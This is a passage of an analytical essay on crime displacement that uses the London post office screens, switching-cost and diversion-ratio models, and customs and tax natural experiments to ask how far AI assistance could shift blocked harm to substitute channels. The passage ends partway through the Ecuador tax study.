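# How switching costs and capability gaps decide how much blocked harm reappears

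## Blocked harm, substitute channels and the costs of switching

Crime displacement is the shift of offending to another place, time, target or method after the original one becomes harder. Criminologists took up the term in the 1970s, and it became the standard objection to locks, cameras and police patrols, which were said to move crime around without reducing the total. The same objection can be raised against bans on hazardous materials and the refusals that AI companies train into their models, because some of the people they stop can look for another way to cause harm. How many do so, and how much harm they then cause, plausibly depends on how difficult or expensive the alternative is.

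### The post office screens

In the early 1980s the London postal region had some 1,300 sub-post offices, small branches usually housed in private shops such as newsagents, with a security screen between staff and the public. Robbery incidents rose from 70 in 1980 to 250 in 1981 and 266 in 1982. One established method was to smash through the screen, sometimes with a sledgehammer. Between October 1981 and March 1985 the Post Office strengthened nearly all the screens and trained sub-postmasters in security, and by 1985 incidents had fallen to 121. In *Preventing Robberies at Sub-Post Offices*, an evaluation for the British Home Office, Ekblom (1987) examined records of 1,303 incidents to see how robbers had responded.

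Some robbers fell back on pointing a gun at the staff behind the screen. This took little preparation, because robbers had already been carrying guns in two-thirds of the physical attacks. The change could be as small as aiming a shotgun at the staff instead of hitting the screen with its butt. Gun threats at the screen failed more than twice as often as they succeeded, whereas 65% of physical attacks on the screen had succeeded at the height of the robbery wave. Ekblom suspected that many of these robbers were nervous and ill-prepared, and the alarm figures support him. Staff sounded the alarm during 150 attacks in 1985 and 1986, and the robbers carried on in only 11 of them.

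(The case also circulates in a garbled form. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, part of a guide for crime analysts, presents the sledgehammers as the robbers' answer to new barriers. In Ekblom's report they are the old method, and the gun threat is the answer.)

### Counting what comes back

A channel is one way of causing a particular kind of harm. Smashing the screen, threatening staff through it and ambushing a cash delivery on the pavement were three channels for robbing the Post Office. An actor's next-best channel is the one they would choose if their preferred channel were closed. Desistance means giving up the harmful act instead of switching channels.

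The displacement share is the harm that a block causes in other channels, divided by the harm it removes from the blocked channel. If a new identity check removes 100 frauds a year and leads to 30 extra frauds elsewhere, the share is 0.3. If each new fraud does twice the damage of an old one, the share measured by damage is 0.6. A value between 0 and 1 is partial displacement, and a value of about 1 is full displacement. The share can exceed 1 if the substitutes are numerous or harmful enough. It can also fall below 0 when offenders overestimate the reach of a block and avoid unprotected targets too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

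In the post office case, the displacement share depends heavily on whether one counts all incidents or only successful robberies. Ekblom compared the change in each method of attack with the decline he would have expected without the new security. The two methods that the Post Office had blocked (smashing the screen, and getting in through insecure doors or hatches) produced 14 fewer incidents a year than expected, while gun threats and various other methods produced 22 more. Counted this way, the displacement share was about 1.6, and the initiative appears to have increased the total number of incidents above what was expected. But about two-thirds of the extra incidents failed. If one counts only successful robberies, his figures imply roughly 15 prevented and 8 extra, a share of about a half.

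Neither number is obviously correct. A failed robbery costs the Post Office no money, but somebody may still have faced a shotgun. The evidence on physical harm is also mixed. In 1985–86, 94% of gun incidents at sub-post offices passed without injury, compared with 73% of incidents without guns. But in American statistics that Ekblom cites, there were 9 deaths per thousand gun robberies and 1.7 per thousand other robberies. Whether a switch to guns made the average robbery more or less harmful depends on how much weight one gives to the rare deaths.

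A harder problem is to separate displacement from growth that would have happened without the block. In the fraud example, suppose that fraud in the other channels was already rising by 20 cases a year. An observer would see 50 extra cases and might report a share of 0.5, although the block caused only 30 of them. The denominator has the same problem, since some of the harm that vanished from the blocked channel might have vanished anyway. Policing researchers address this by comparing neighbouring areas. Ekblom had no untreated post offices for comparison and needed a proxy.

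Ekblom used two baselines to estimate what would have happened without the initiative. The first was attacks on staff and customers outside the screened area, which a better screen could hardly prevent. These fell by 62%, and if the other methods would have fallen as steeply anyway, the initiative prevented only 7 successful robberies a year. The second was robbery of other London businesses, which fell by 12% after a generous allowance for displaced post office robbers. On that baseline, the initiative prevented 87 a year. Ekblom's own judgement was about 45. The displacement estimate also depends on the baseline. It counts 22 incidents as extra because it assumes attacks outside the screened area would otherwise have fallen by 62%, and most or all of those 22 would disappear if the expected fall were 12%. The case clearly shows that robbers changed tactics and that the new tactic often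 failed, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular displacement share.

As robberies inside the branches fell, ambushes of Post Office staff delivering cash rose to 42 a year, of which 32 succeeded. Ekblom concluded that the rise was at least partly coincidental. Raids on cash in transit were rising across London, and both increases seem to have begun before the Post Office acted. Its investigators also believed that the delivery gangs were in part different people. Ekblom could not examine offenders' records to settle how much of the rise was coincidental. If the screens caused all 32 successful ambushes, the displaced share would be 0.37 against the 87 robberies prevented, and more than 4 against the 7.

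Researchers also disagree about who has to switch, and how soon, for harm to count as displaced. In *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, Barnes shows that they define displacement so differently that it can come out as impossible, inevitable or anything in between. Some count only replacement crimes committed by the thwarted offender, in one study on the same day. Others would include a burglar who hears of an arrest and avoids the neighbourhood. Barnes extends the idea to young offenders who rob convenience stores because bank burglary became too difficult before their time. The displacement share is an aggregate measure, so it includes substitute harm regardless of who commits it. But the block must have caused that harm, which becomes harder to check as the time window lengthens.

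### What a switch costs

The switching cost is the extra money, skill, time and detection risk that the next-best channel involves compared with the blocked one. Money pays for equipment or accomplices. Skill covers what the actor has to know and be able to do. Barnes gives the example of a cheque forger who turns to credit-card fraud and needs different knowledge, even though the crime and the reward are fairly similar. Time goes into learning, planning and waiting for an opportunity. The added risk of detection tends to be highest at the start, since the forger's first few attempts at card fraud are the most likely to end in failure or arrest.

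The parts of a switching cost can vary independently. For a robber already holding a shotgun, the gun threat at the screen took no extra money and almost no time, which helps to explain why robbers sometimes switched in the middle of a raid. That haste may also be why they did it so poorly. The delivery raid needed far more planning and accurate timing, but it also paid better, and the actor considers rewards as well as switching costs. He compares the reward from the next-best channel, after all its costs, with what he gets from desisting. Economists have turned this comparison into formal models. The basic prediction is that if the rewards stay the same, a lower switching cost should leave fewer people who prefer to give up.

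Switching to a new channel can involve a one-off set-up cost, such as the months spent learning a technique, and running costs that recur with each use, such as materials and the risk of arrest. If a new type of fraud costs £1,000 to learn and equip, and then £10 each time, the average cost per fraud is £210 for someone who plans five and £12 for someone who plans five hundred. The same block could therefore stop nearly all the occasional offenders and hardly any of the prolific ones, and the displacement share would depend on which group had been doing most of the harm.

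Set-up costs also have a lasting effect on displacement, because an offender who has learned a substitute method keeps the skill. Barnes warns that a series of minor obstacles, each requiring a small adjustment, lets offenders learn new methods almost at their own pace and may leave them knowing more methods than when they started. He would rather force large, disorienting changes, and he borrows the criminologist John Eck's idea of "familiarity decay", which holds that offenders are less likely to switch to less familiar alternatives. The hypothesis is sensible, but Barnes admits that researchers knew little about how displacement takes place, and he leaves open whether defenders should introduce their measures all at once or one after another.

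A capability gap is the difference between the skill or resources that a channel demands and those that an actor has. A large enough reward can outweigh a switching cost, but it cannot overcome a wide enough capability gap. If a van carries enough cash, a robber deterred only by the switching cost will attempt a delivery raid, but one who cannot organise an ambush will still be unable to carry it out. Ekblom thought the screens were as likely to have made less able robbers drop out as to have pushed others up to delivery raids. Those who dropped out would have desisted because they lacked the ability, without necessarily losing the will to rob.

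Capability gaps are seldom permanent. People practise, recruit a partner or find a teacher, and once any of these options is available, the gap becomes a switching cost in time or money. The distinction still matters when help becomes easier to get. Slightly lowering a switching cost brings in people who were already close to switching, whereas closing a gap brings in people who lacked the ability to switch whatever the cost, and there may be many of them. Uplift, the improvement in a person's success or speed at a task from AI assistance, could do either, and an average gain in speed does not show which has happened.

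### The hydraulic view and its critics

All of this assumes that blocked offenders make a choice. On an older view, usually called "hydraulic", they do not, because the pressure to offend is fixed and will find another outlet if one closes. *Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) described the conventional belief that physical obstacles only suppress an impulse, which will come out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* distinguishes two reasons people have given for this view. One is psychological, that a propensity to offend builds up until it must discharge. The other is financial, that professional criminals and addicts need a certain income from crime and will get it one way or another. If either reason is right, the displacement share should be about 1, and the switching cost should make little difference to it.

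The financial version is more plausible than the psychological one, because some people do have debts or a drug habit to pay for. But it still assumes that they can't lower their income target. *Step 12* argues that bank robbers, like everyone else, sometimes have to live on less, and that addicts adapt to shortages by using smaller amounts or drugs they like less.

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, treated offending as the outcome of decisions. They introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the particular mix of opportunities, costs and benefits of each kind of crime. An offender favours a crime for its mix. When something blocks that crime, he looks for another with a similar mix, and if he finds none that suits him he may well stop. Displacement therefore depends on the available substitutes, and one can try to predict it from how closely they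 resemble the blocked crime. Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, a review of the empirical literature, likewise reports that offenders are most likely to switch when the alternatives are familiar or share these properties.

A weakness of the theory is that similarity is easy to see afterwards. If robbers move from screened counters to delivery vans, researchers can say that both involve Post Office cash, and if they don't, researchers can say that an ambush takes planning. To test the theory properly, researchers have to set out the money, skill, time and risk each substitute involves before they find out where the offenders went.

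The evidence gathered by the mid-1990s counted against the hydraulic view, which holds that displacement is inevitable. *Step 12* describes a Dutch review of 55 studies in which 22 found no displacement, and none of the other 33 found as much crime displaced as prevented. These counts probably overstate the success of prevention somewhat. Barnes points out that successful programmes are more likely to be evaluated and have their results published, and that a few dozen displaced offences, scattered over several other kinds of crime, will go unnoticed in the ordinary totals. He also notes that critics who defended inevitable displacement were hard to find in the recent literature, where supporters of prevention seemed to be arguing both sides. The hydraulic view is probably best treated as the limiting case in which switching costs do not matter.

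Short of that limit, it is unclear whether a lower switching cost raises the displacement share, as Cornish and Clarke's account implies, and whether AI assistance lowers that cost enough to matter. Establishing the first would not establish the second, because an assistant that supplies missing skill may leave the need for money, the waiting and the risk of arrest largely unchanged. Its effect on the displacement share then depends on which of these four obstacles had been stopping people.

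## Economic models of when a blocked actor switches

Economists usually combine money, skill, time and the risk of arrest into a single price for each channel, then ask who would still pay the higher price once the cheaper channel has closed. They can then calculate the displacement share from assumptions about costs and gains. All the numbers in the worked examples are invented, and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

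### One importer with two methods

Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, a study of customs reform in the Philippines, models a firm that can avoid import duties by either of two smuggling methods. Let T be the duty owed on all the firm's goods and r the fraction of the goods that it smuggles. Smuggling saves the firm Tr. Against that, the firm pays a fixed cost F for such things as false documents or a front company, and a running cost γr² that depends on how much it smuggles. (Yang's fixed cost includes some upkeep, so it is a little broader than a one-off set-up cost.) The net benefit of a method is

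B = Tr − γr² − F

The running cost rises with the square of the smuggling rate. Yang's reasons are that the authorities may pursue large smugglers harder and that a large quantity is more difficult to hide. The firm therefore gains by smuggling more until the cost of a little extra smuggling, 2γr, has risen to equal the extra duty saved, T. Its best smuggling rate is

r* = T / (2γ)

and putting this rate back into the first equation gives the most that the firm can earn from the method:

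B* = T² / (4γ) − F

Now suppose that method 2 costs more to set up than method 1 but less to run, so that F2 is larger than F1 and γ2 is smaller than γ1. Method 2 is the better choice if

T² / (4γ2) − F2 > T² / (4γ1) − F1

Collecting the terms in T on one side and taking the square root turns this into a threshold:

T > 2√[γ1γ2(F2 − F1) / (γ1 − γ2)]

The firm switches only if it has enough duty at stake to justify the extra set-up cost.

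Suppose a firm has 70 at stake. Method 1 has no set-up cost and a running cost γ1 of 100. Method 2 costs 16 to set up and has a running cost γ2 of 50. The firm's stake is below the switching threshold of 80, so it uses method 1. It smuggles 35% of its goods and earns 12.25, compared with the 8.5 it would have earned with method 2. The government then steps up enforcement against method 1, and γ1 doubles to 200. If the firm kept using method 1, it would halve its smuggling rate to 17.5% and earn about 6.1. But the threshold has fallen to about 65, so the firm now earns more with method 2. Because method 2 has a lower running cost, the firm's most profitable smuggling rate rises to 70%.

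The block removes 0.35 from the first channel and adds 0.70 to the second, a displacement share of 2. The firm's profit falls from 12.25 to 8.5, and the government loses twice as much duty. This is probably the most useful result in Yang's model. A high set-up cost keeps people out of a channel, but those who pay it because of a block may cause more harm than they did before.

The result depends on method 2 being cheaper to run. If method 2 had no set-up cost and γ2 were 140, the firm would still switch after the crackdown, but it would then smuggle 25% of its goods, and the displacement share would be about 0.71.

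Yang assumes that all firms are identical and import a fixed quantity, so either all of them switch or none do. If firms instead have different amounts at stake, then with the original numbers only those with between about 65 and 80 switch. A firm with 60 at stake stays with method 1 after the crackdown and halves its smuggling from 30% to 15%. A firm with 90 at stake was already using method 2, so the crackdown does not affect it. If there are four firms with 60 at stake for every one with 70, the crackdown removes 60.5 of evaded duty from method 1 and adds 49 to method 2. The displacement share is then 0.81, even though the firm that switched doubled its smuggling.

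The model also assumes that each firm uses one method at a time. In a fuller version, Yang shows that firms may choose to do so if the risk depends on the total amount smuggled and the second method costs enough to set up. The assumption about risk is reasonable where officials can tell that a company imports suspiciously little for its size, whichever method it uses.

Yang derives predictions from the threshold and then tests them with customs records. Displacement should rise with both the tariff rate and the volume of imports, since T is their product. Each should matter less when the other is already high, because a firm far above the threshold will switch anyway.

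### Many actors with different gains

Most blocks face a crowd of people, some of whom want to do the harmful thing much more than others. Suppose that each person gains v from one harmful act, that the act costs c1 by the blocked channel and c1 + s by the next-best one, and that it does the same harm either way. The switching cost is s. Before the block, everyone whose gain exceeds c1 acts. After the first channel closes completely, everyone whose gain exceeds c1 + s still acts, and the rest desist. The displacement share is the second group as a proportion of the first:

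P(v > c1 + s) / P(v > c1)

where P stands for the proportion of people for whom the condition holds. This says that displacement depends on how many of the blocked people had gains to spare. To get a number out of it, one has to assume how the gains are spread.

A common choice is the exponential distribution, in which small gains are frequent and large ones increasingly rare. If the mean gain is μ, the proportion of people with a gain above x is exp(−x/μ), and the displacement share simplifies to

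exp(−s/μ)

With a mean gain of 1,000, a switching cost of 2,000 gives a share of 0.14, and a switching cost of 500 gives 0.61. The original cost c1 does not affect the share because, when gains are exponentially distributed, each additional 1,000 of cost deters the same proportion of the people who remain (about 63% when the mean gain is 1,000), whatever the starting cost.

The same model shows why a partial block can be misleading. Suppose the authorities raise the cost of using the first channel by less than s instead of closing it. Nobody switches, because the first channel is still cheaper, and everyone who leaves it desists. An evaluator would measure a displacement share of zero. Once the added cost passes s, everyone still willing to act switches at once, and the share jumps to exp(−s/μ). Real switching costs differ between people, which would smooth the jump, but a low share under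 mild enforcement is still poor evidence of what would happen under strict enforcement.

### People who cannot use the second channel

So far anyone can switch who is willing to pay. A capability gap can be added by supposing that only a fraction q of people are able to use the second channel at all. If ability has nothing to do with how much a person stands to gain, the displacement share becomes

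q × exp(−s/μ)

If AI assistance raises q from 0.2 to 0.8 and halves the switching cost from 0.5 to 0.25 of the mean gain, the share rises from 0.12 to 0.62. Most of the increase comes from q. Raising q alone would increase the share to 0.49, compared with 0.16 from halving the switching cost alone. While q is 0.2, the share cannot exceed 0.2 even if there is no switching cost.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. Roughly, the first raises q and the second lowers running costs. How much AI provides of each is an empirical question.

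The assumption that ability is independent of gain is doubtful, because organised groups plausibly have both more skill and more to gain. In the example above, if the able 20% were the people with the most to gain, all of them would switch and the share would start at 0.2 instead of 0.12, whereas if they had the least to gain, none would switch and it would start at zero. An assistant will therefore raise displacement more by giving skill to people with a strong motive than by giving the same skill to people with little interest.

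### When AI makes both channels cheaper

An AI assistant that helps with the second channel may well help with the first too. How the displacement share changes then depends on how the relative costs of the two channels change and on how the gains are spread.

Suppose the first channel costs 1,000, the second costs 3,000, and AI halves both. If gains are exponentially distributed with an average of 1,000, the displacement share rises from 0.14 to 0.37, because the difference between the costs falls from 2,000 to 1,000. But gains might instead follow a Pareto distribution, in which very large gains are still rare but much more common than in the exponential case. Above the smallest possible gain, the fraction of people who gain more than x is then proportional to 1/x raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, the displacement share is (c1/c2)^1.5, where c1 is the cost of the first channel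 and c2 is the full cost of the second. The share is 0.19 both before and after AI, because halving both costs leaves their ratio unchanged.

In the Pareto case, only the ratio of the two costs matters, because tripling the cost always deters the same proportion of people. The second channel costs three times as much as the first both before and after the halving. In the exponential case, tripling a cost of 500 deters far fewer people than tripling a cost of 1,000. The table shows more illustrative cases.

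| Effect of AI | Cost of first channel | Cost of second channel | Share with exponential gains | Share with Pareto gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Halves both costs | 500 | 1,500 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Takes 500 off both costs | 500 | 2,500 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Takes 1,000 off the second only | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Halves the first only | 500 | 3,000 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

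Thus AI can lower the cost of every channel and leave the displacement share the same, or even reduce it, while more people do harm. The share measures how well a block works against the harm that would otherwise have occurred, and AI can increase that harm. In the Pareto case, halving both costs leaves the share at 0.19 but nearly triples the number of people who act, with or without the block. In the exponential case, the proportion of all potential actors who still do harm after the block rises from 5% to 22%.

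Rodriguez and colleagues give a reason to expect the outcome in the fourth row of the table more often than the others. Their "cost collapse" argument is that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could drastically reduce the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive, slow or dependent on expertise. A next-best channel is often next-best because it contains such a stage, so its cost would fall furthest. They propose to track this as statisticians track inflation, by regularly measuring how much AI reduces the cost of each stage across a representative "basket" of attack types. The basket would be very useful for predicting displacement if someone compared the costs of substitute channels with one another as well as with their past levels.

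The argument has an important exception when the block consists of an AI company's refusals, because the closed channel is then the one in which its model was helping. The better that help was, the more an actor loses without it. Here AI has mainly made the first channel easier to use, as in the last row, so the displacement share should be low unless the actor can get similar help from another model.

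### Set-up costs and repeated use

The simple model can also include set-up costs. If the second channel costs F more to set up and the same to run, the switching cost per use is F/n for someone who plans n uses. With an extra set-up cost of 2,000 and, as before, exponentially distributed gains per act with a mean of 1,000, the displacement share is 0.14 for people who would act once, 0.61 for those who would act four times and 0.90 for those who would act twenty times.

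It is therefore important to count acts as well as people. Suppose one-time offenders and twenty-time offenders each accounted for half of the blocked acts, so there were twenty one-time offenders for every twenty-time offender. Only about 17% of the blocked people would switch, but about 52% of the blocked harm would come back. A survey showing that five out of six offenders had given up would be accurate, but it would make the block look much more effective than it was.

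Spreading a cost over many uses also requires having the money to pay it up front. Someone with no savings who cannot borrow will not switch, even if they could recover 2,000 over twenty uses. Yang suggests that organised groups may be especially prone to move to methods with high set-up costs because they are less likely to be short of cash.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to financially motivated cybercrime. In its toy model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the up-front cost of finding a weakness and developing a way to use it. An attack on a program with 10,000 users probably costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. With an up-front cost of 50,000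 and a profit of 5 per victim (illustrative figures again), an attack needs 10,000 victims to break even. If a language model cuts the up-front cost to 5,000, a thousand victims are enough, and many small targets that were not worth attacking become possible substitutes when a large one improves its defences. Carlini and colleagues expected much less effect on state hackers, who already had the resources they needed and so, in the terms used above, a q close to 1.

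They also argue that the unreliability of language models hardly matters here, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. That is fair where a failed attempt does the attacker no further harm, but much less convincing for channels in which a failure alerts the victim or the police, so the argument cannot be applied to displacement in general.

Running costs may remain even when set-up costs fall. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found that users were adapting to generative AI, but found little evidence that it was making a significant difference. Automated tools looked easy to deploy but became complicated to manage in large numbers, particularly where companies took effective countermeasures. Managing them took skill, though not necessarily in programming. If that is generally true, AI might bring many people into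 a new channel without letting most of them do much harm. However, forum discussions are an imperfect guide, since the most successful users may have little reason to post.

### The price of being caught

To add detection risk to the other costs, one has to express it in the same units. The standard method, which goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), multiplies the probability of punishment by the size of the penalty. If a person considers a prison sentence as bad as losing 20,000, a 5% chance of it counts as a cost of 1,000. If the chance is 10% in the next-best channel, the cost there is 2,000, so detection risk adds 1,000 to the switching cost. The extra risk that beginners run works like a set-up cost.

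Multiplying the probability of a penalty by its size treats a 5% chance of losing 20,000 as equal to a certain loss of 1,000. A severe but unlikely penalty in the second channel would deter people who dislike risk more than this formula implies.

The difference between the penalties matters as well as their level. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) includes marginal deterrence among its extensions of the basic theory. This is the idea that penalties should rise with harm so that people who offend anyway have a reason to choose the lesser offence. If the law punishes a harmful substitute no more than a mild one, the threat of punishment gives blocked actors no reason to choose the mild one.

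AI could raise or lower this part of the switching cost. People who can ask a chatbot don't need to approach an accomplice, who might inform on them. But forum users in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* pointed out that chatbots give the police a way to watch what people are doing. An assistant could therefore reduce the skill a channel requires while making it riskier to use.

### Several substitutes

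If a blocked actor has several equally rewarding substitutes, only the one with the lowest switching cost affects displacement. Suppose three substitutes have switching costs of 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000. If gains are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1,000, the displacement share is 0.14, the same as if the first substitute were the only one. Reducing the second cost from 2,500 to 2,100 doesn't change the share, but reducing the third from 3,000 to 500 raises it to 0.61. The average switching cost is therefore a poor guide to displacement, because AI could increase displacement greatly by making one substitute easy while leaving nearly all the others as difficult as before. If the rewards differ, the actor picks the substitute with the highest gain after costs, which may not be the one with the lowest switching cost.

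Additional substitutes also help people who lack ability. If 20% of people can use each of three channels, and the ability to use one is independent of the ability to use the others, then 49% can use at least one. In practice the same people probably tend to be able to use all three, so the true figure would be lower.

### The diversion ratio

When two companies want to merge, competition authorities need to know how many of the customers who left one after a price rise would go to the other. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, define the diversion ratio between two products as the number of customers who switch from the first to the second divided by the number who leave the first. This is very close to a displacement share for a single substitute, measured in people. Economists say that customers who stop buying altogether choose the outside option,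 which corresponds to desistance.

The simplest way to predict the ratio uses the plain logit model, a standard model of how people choose from a list of options. It gives

diversion from 1 to 2 = share2 / (1 − share1)

where the shares are the proportions of people who chose each option before the change. Suppose that 40% of potential offenders use the channel that is about to close, 30% use channel A, 10% use channel B and 20% do not offend. Of those who lose their channel, the formula sends 50% to A and 17% to B, and the remaining 33% desist. The displacement share is 0.67. No data on costs are necessary, and this makes the formula tempting.

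The formula's main flaw is that it ignores how similar the channels are. If the closed channel is a type of cheque fraud, B is a slightly different type and A is burglary, we would expect most of the forgers to move to B. But the formula predicts that three times as many will move to A, because A was more popular. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (2022), from a US Federal Trade Commission conference, raises the related objection to measures of market concentration that products in the same market are not all equally good substitutes, and some products outside it may compete with those inside.

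The outside option causes a further problem for crime, because the analyst has to decide who might offend. The example counted only those people. If it had included the whole population, the three channels might have shares of 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.1%, with 99.2% of people not offending. The formula would then predict a displacement share of 0.004, even though the offenders are the same and only the number of law-abiding people in the denominator has changed.

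*Win/Loss Data and Consumer Switching Costs* (Qiu, Sawada and Sheu, 2022) shows that the formula also fails when people find it costly to change from what they did last time. (The paper uses "switching cost" for this cost alone, not for the full extra cost of the next-best channel.) The correct ratio is then a weighted average over groups of customers with different past choices. Suppose that of 100 blocked offenders, 80 have never used the second channel and 10% of them would move to it, while 20 have used it before and 70% of them would go back. The displacement share is 0.22, and it would be higher if more of the offenders had used the second channel before. The share therefore can't be inferred from that channel's current popularity.

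Observing who actually switches can help, but the result depends on the kind of change observed. Conlon and Mortimer show that a small price rise drives away the customers who care most about price, whereas removing a product moves all of its customers, including the loyal ones. In their estimates from car-market data, the share choosing the outside option (buying none of the cars in the market) was about 30% lower when a car was removed than when its price rose slightly. The two measures must agree only if demand is linear or follows the plain logit model. A displacement share measured after a minor increase in enforcement may therefore be too low for a complete ban, just as nobody in the simple model switched until the added cost exceeded s.

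### Actors who misjudge the costs

These calculations use the true costs, but people act on what they believe the costs to be. Polinsky and Shavell treat imperfect knowledge of the probability and size of sanctions as another extension of the basic theory, and people can also misjudge the skill and time that switching takes. If the true switching cost is 500 but people think it is 2,000, the displacement share in the exponential example is 0.14 instead of 0.61. An AI assistant that corrected this belief would raise displacement more than fourfold without making switching any easier.

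It is at least as plausible that people underestimate the cost of switching. If the true cost is 2,000 and people think it is 500, 61% of them will try the second channel, though it is worth the cost for only 14%. Many will fail or get less than they hoped, and some may give up after a few attempts. The rushed gun threats at the London post office screens, most of which failed, look more like this than like the decisions of Yang's importer. The displacement share could then be high for attempts and low for completed harm, and it could fall over time as people learned the true cost. An assistant that encouraged unfounded confidence would increase attempts even if it gave no real help.

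People may also not know about every substitute, in which case the lowest-cost one matters only for those who have heard of it. An assistant that told others about it would in effect add a channel. Conlon and Mortimer note that, in their framework, the ratio of switchers to leavers remains a good measure even when people make such mistakes. However, the ratio can then no longer be predicted from true costs.

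Another assumption in these models is that changing one product does not affect how attractive people find the others. A shopper has little reason to avoid coffee because tea has become more expensive. For crime, however, a diffusion of benefits breaks the assumption and can make the displacement share negative, which none of the cost formulas above allows. The assumption can also fail when many people move at once. The newcomers may attract police to the second channel and make it riskier for everyone, or they may support a trade in tools and advice that makes it easier to use. A switching cost measured before a block may therefore be wrong soon after it.

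## Natural experiments in which much of the harm came back

The models give a displacement share only once someone has supplied the costs and gains. Natural experiments start from observed outcomes instead. A government or company blocks a channel for one group or place but not another, and researchers compare what happened in each.

Suppose a new identity check takes effect in one region. The blocked type of fraud falls there by 30 cases, compared with 10 in a similar region without the check, so the estimated effect is a fall of 20. If another type of fraud rises by 12 in the first region and by 4 in the second, the check caused 8 extra cases, and the displacement share is 8/20, or 0.4. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It uses a comparison group, which Ekblom lacked in his study of the London post offices.

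The method removes the effect of anything that changed both regions equally, such as a recession. Researchers must assume that, without the block, fraud would have changed by the same amount in both regions. They cannot observe this, but they can check whether fraud in the two regions rose and fell together before the block. If offenders move from the blocked region to the other one, the extra fraud there makes the block look more effective than it was, and the analysis misses the displacement.

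### Small shipments to the Philippines

In the late 1980s the Philippine government began paying private firms to inspect goods before they left certain countries, which made it harder for importers to understate their value to customs. From late 1989 the programme covered nine Asian economies, including Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Shipments with a declared value below $5,000 were exempt, and importers avoided inspection by splitting large consignments or declaring false values. The government cut the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November, both times without warning. Yang compared imports from the nine economies with imports from everywhere else, which needed no inspection.

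At first importers made the smallest adjustment available. The share of goods from the nine arriving in shipments worth $500 to $2,500 rose sharply in May, then fell just as sharply once the lower limit applied. Very little moved below $500. Instead, more goods went to export processing zones, where licensed factories can import materials duty-free. Shipments to the zones were also exempt from inspection.

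| Percentage of imports by value | Nov 1989–Apr 1990 | Nov 1990–Feb 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500–$5,000 shipments, nine inspected economies | 5.1 | 3.7 | −1.4 |
| $500–$5,000 shipments, all others | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Zone shipments, nine inspected economies | 4.9 | 9.1 | +4.2 |
| Zone shipments, all others | 5.2 | 5.7 | +0.5 |

Subtracting one change from the other gives a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the blocked channel and a rise of 3.7 in the zones. Yang's regressions, which hold each country and product at its pre-reform weight, give a fall of 1.7 points and a rise of 2.7, for a displacement share of about 1.6.

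The share is very imprecise, however. Yang's standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 4.7 points for the rise in zone shipments, so some displacement almost certainly occurred. For all the observed channels together, he estimates a rise of 1 point, with a range from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of 3.5. He concludes that he cannot reject no change in total avoidance, but the range also includes a fall nearly as large as the one in the blocked channel itself.

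Yang estimates that the reform brought in an extra $21.9 million in duty on small shipments but lost the government $33.3 million through the zones, a displacement share of about 1.5. Including the cost of inspecting the small shipments, he puts the government's total loss at $36.8 million.

Some of the shift may have been legal. A manufacturer that had been smuggling its raw materials could move its factory into a zone and legally import them duty-free. The government would lose the same revenue, but the law-breaking would have stopped, so a displacement share that counts only crime would be lower. Yang had anecdotes from local informants about goods leaking from the zones into the domestic market, but no measure of how much leaked. On the other hand, he could not observe goods that importers smuggled in without going through customs, so he may have missed some displacement.

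The comparison is reasonably good. Yang found no sign that the two groups diverged in the eighteen months before the reform. Yang also found no significant effect on import volumes, which might have changed if importers had rerouted their goods through uninspected countries. But the treated economies were all Asian. If factories supplied from Asia were expanding in the zones at the time for other reasons, the method would count that growth as displacement.

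Yang also tested his model on 21 product groups. As it predicted, displacement into the zones rose with the tariff rate and with the volume of imports, and each had a smaller effect where the other was already high. For paper products, whose import volume was near the average, a tariff 10 points higher would have moved an extra 1.6% of imports into the zones. Because displacement rose with the tariff, importers were probably not just avoiding the delay of an inspection, which would be equally annoying at any tariff.

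The test is less direct than it looks. With the higher tariff, small shipments of paper would also have fallen by an extra 1.6% of imports. Importers of high-tariff goods had been using the old channel more, so they had more to move. The amount displaced therefore rose with the money at stake, but there is little evidence that the share displaced did. The model's threshold also applies to a firm, but Yang had no data on individual firms and used each product's total imports, and a large product group may consist of many small importers. His fitted equation implies that higher tariffs slightly reduced displacement for machinery, the largest group, where the model predicts only that the effect should fade. This is probably because the equation has a simple form, but it is a reason not to read the coefficients too literally.

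### Revenue and costs in Ecuador

In 2011 and 2012 Ecuador's tax authority emailed firms that had declared less revenue than other sources, such as their customers and credit card records, indicated. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied the response to almost 8,000 of these notices by comparing each firm's tax return before and after the notice. This method assumes that the firm would not otherwise have revised its return. It is weaker than a full difference-in-differences design, but the assumption is plausible because fewer than 1% of firms that received no notice revised their returns. Because the notices concerned past years, firms could change only what they reported, not how much business they had done.

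Most firms did nothing, while between 11% and 19% in each round filed an amended return. Some of the emails never arrived, and the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to respond only if it had delivered the notice by hand. Most of these firms could therefore keep using the old channel and had no need to switch.

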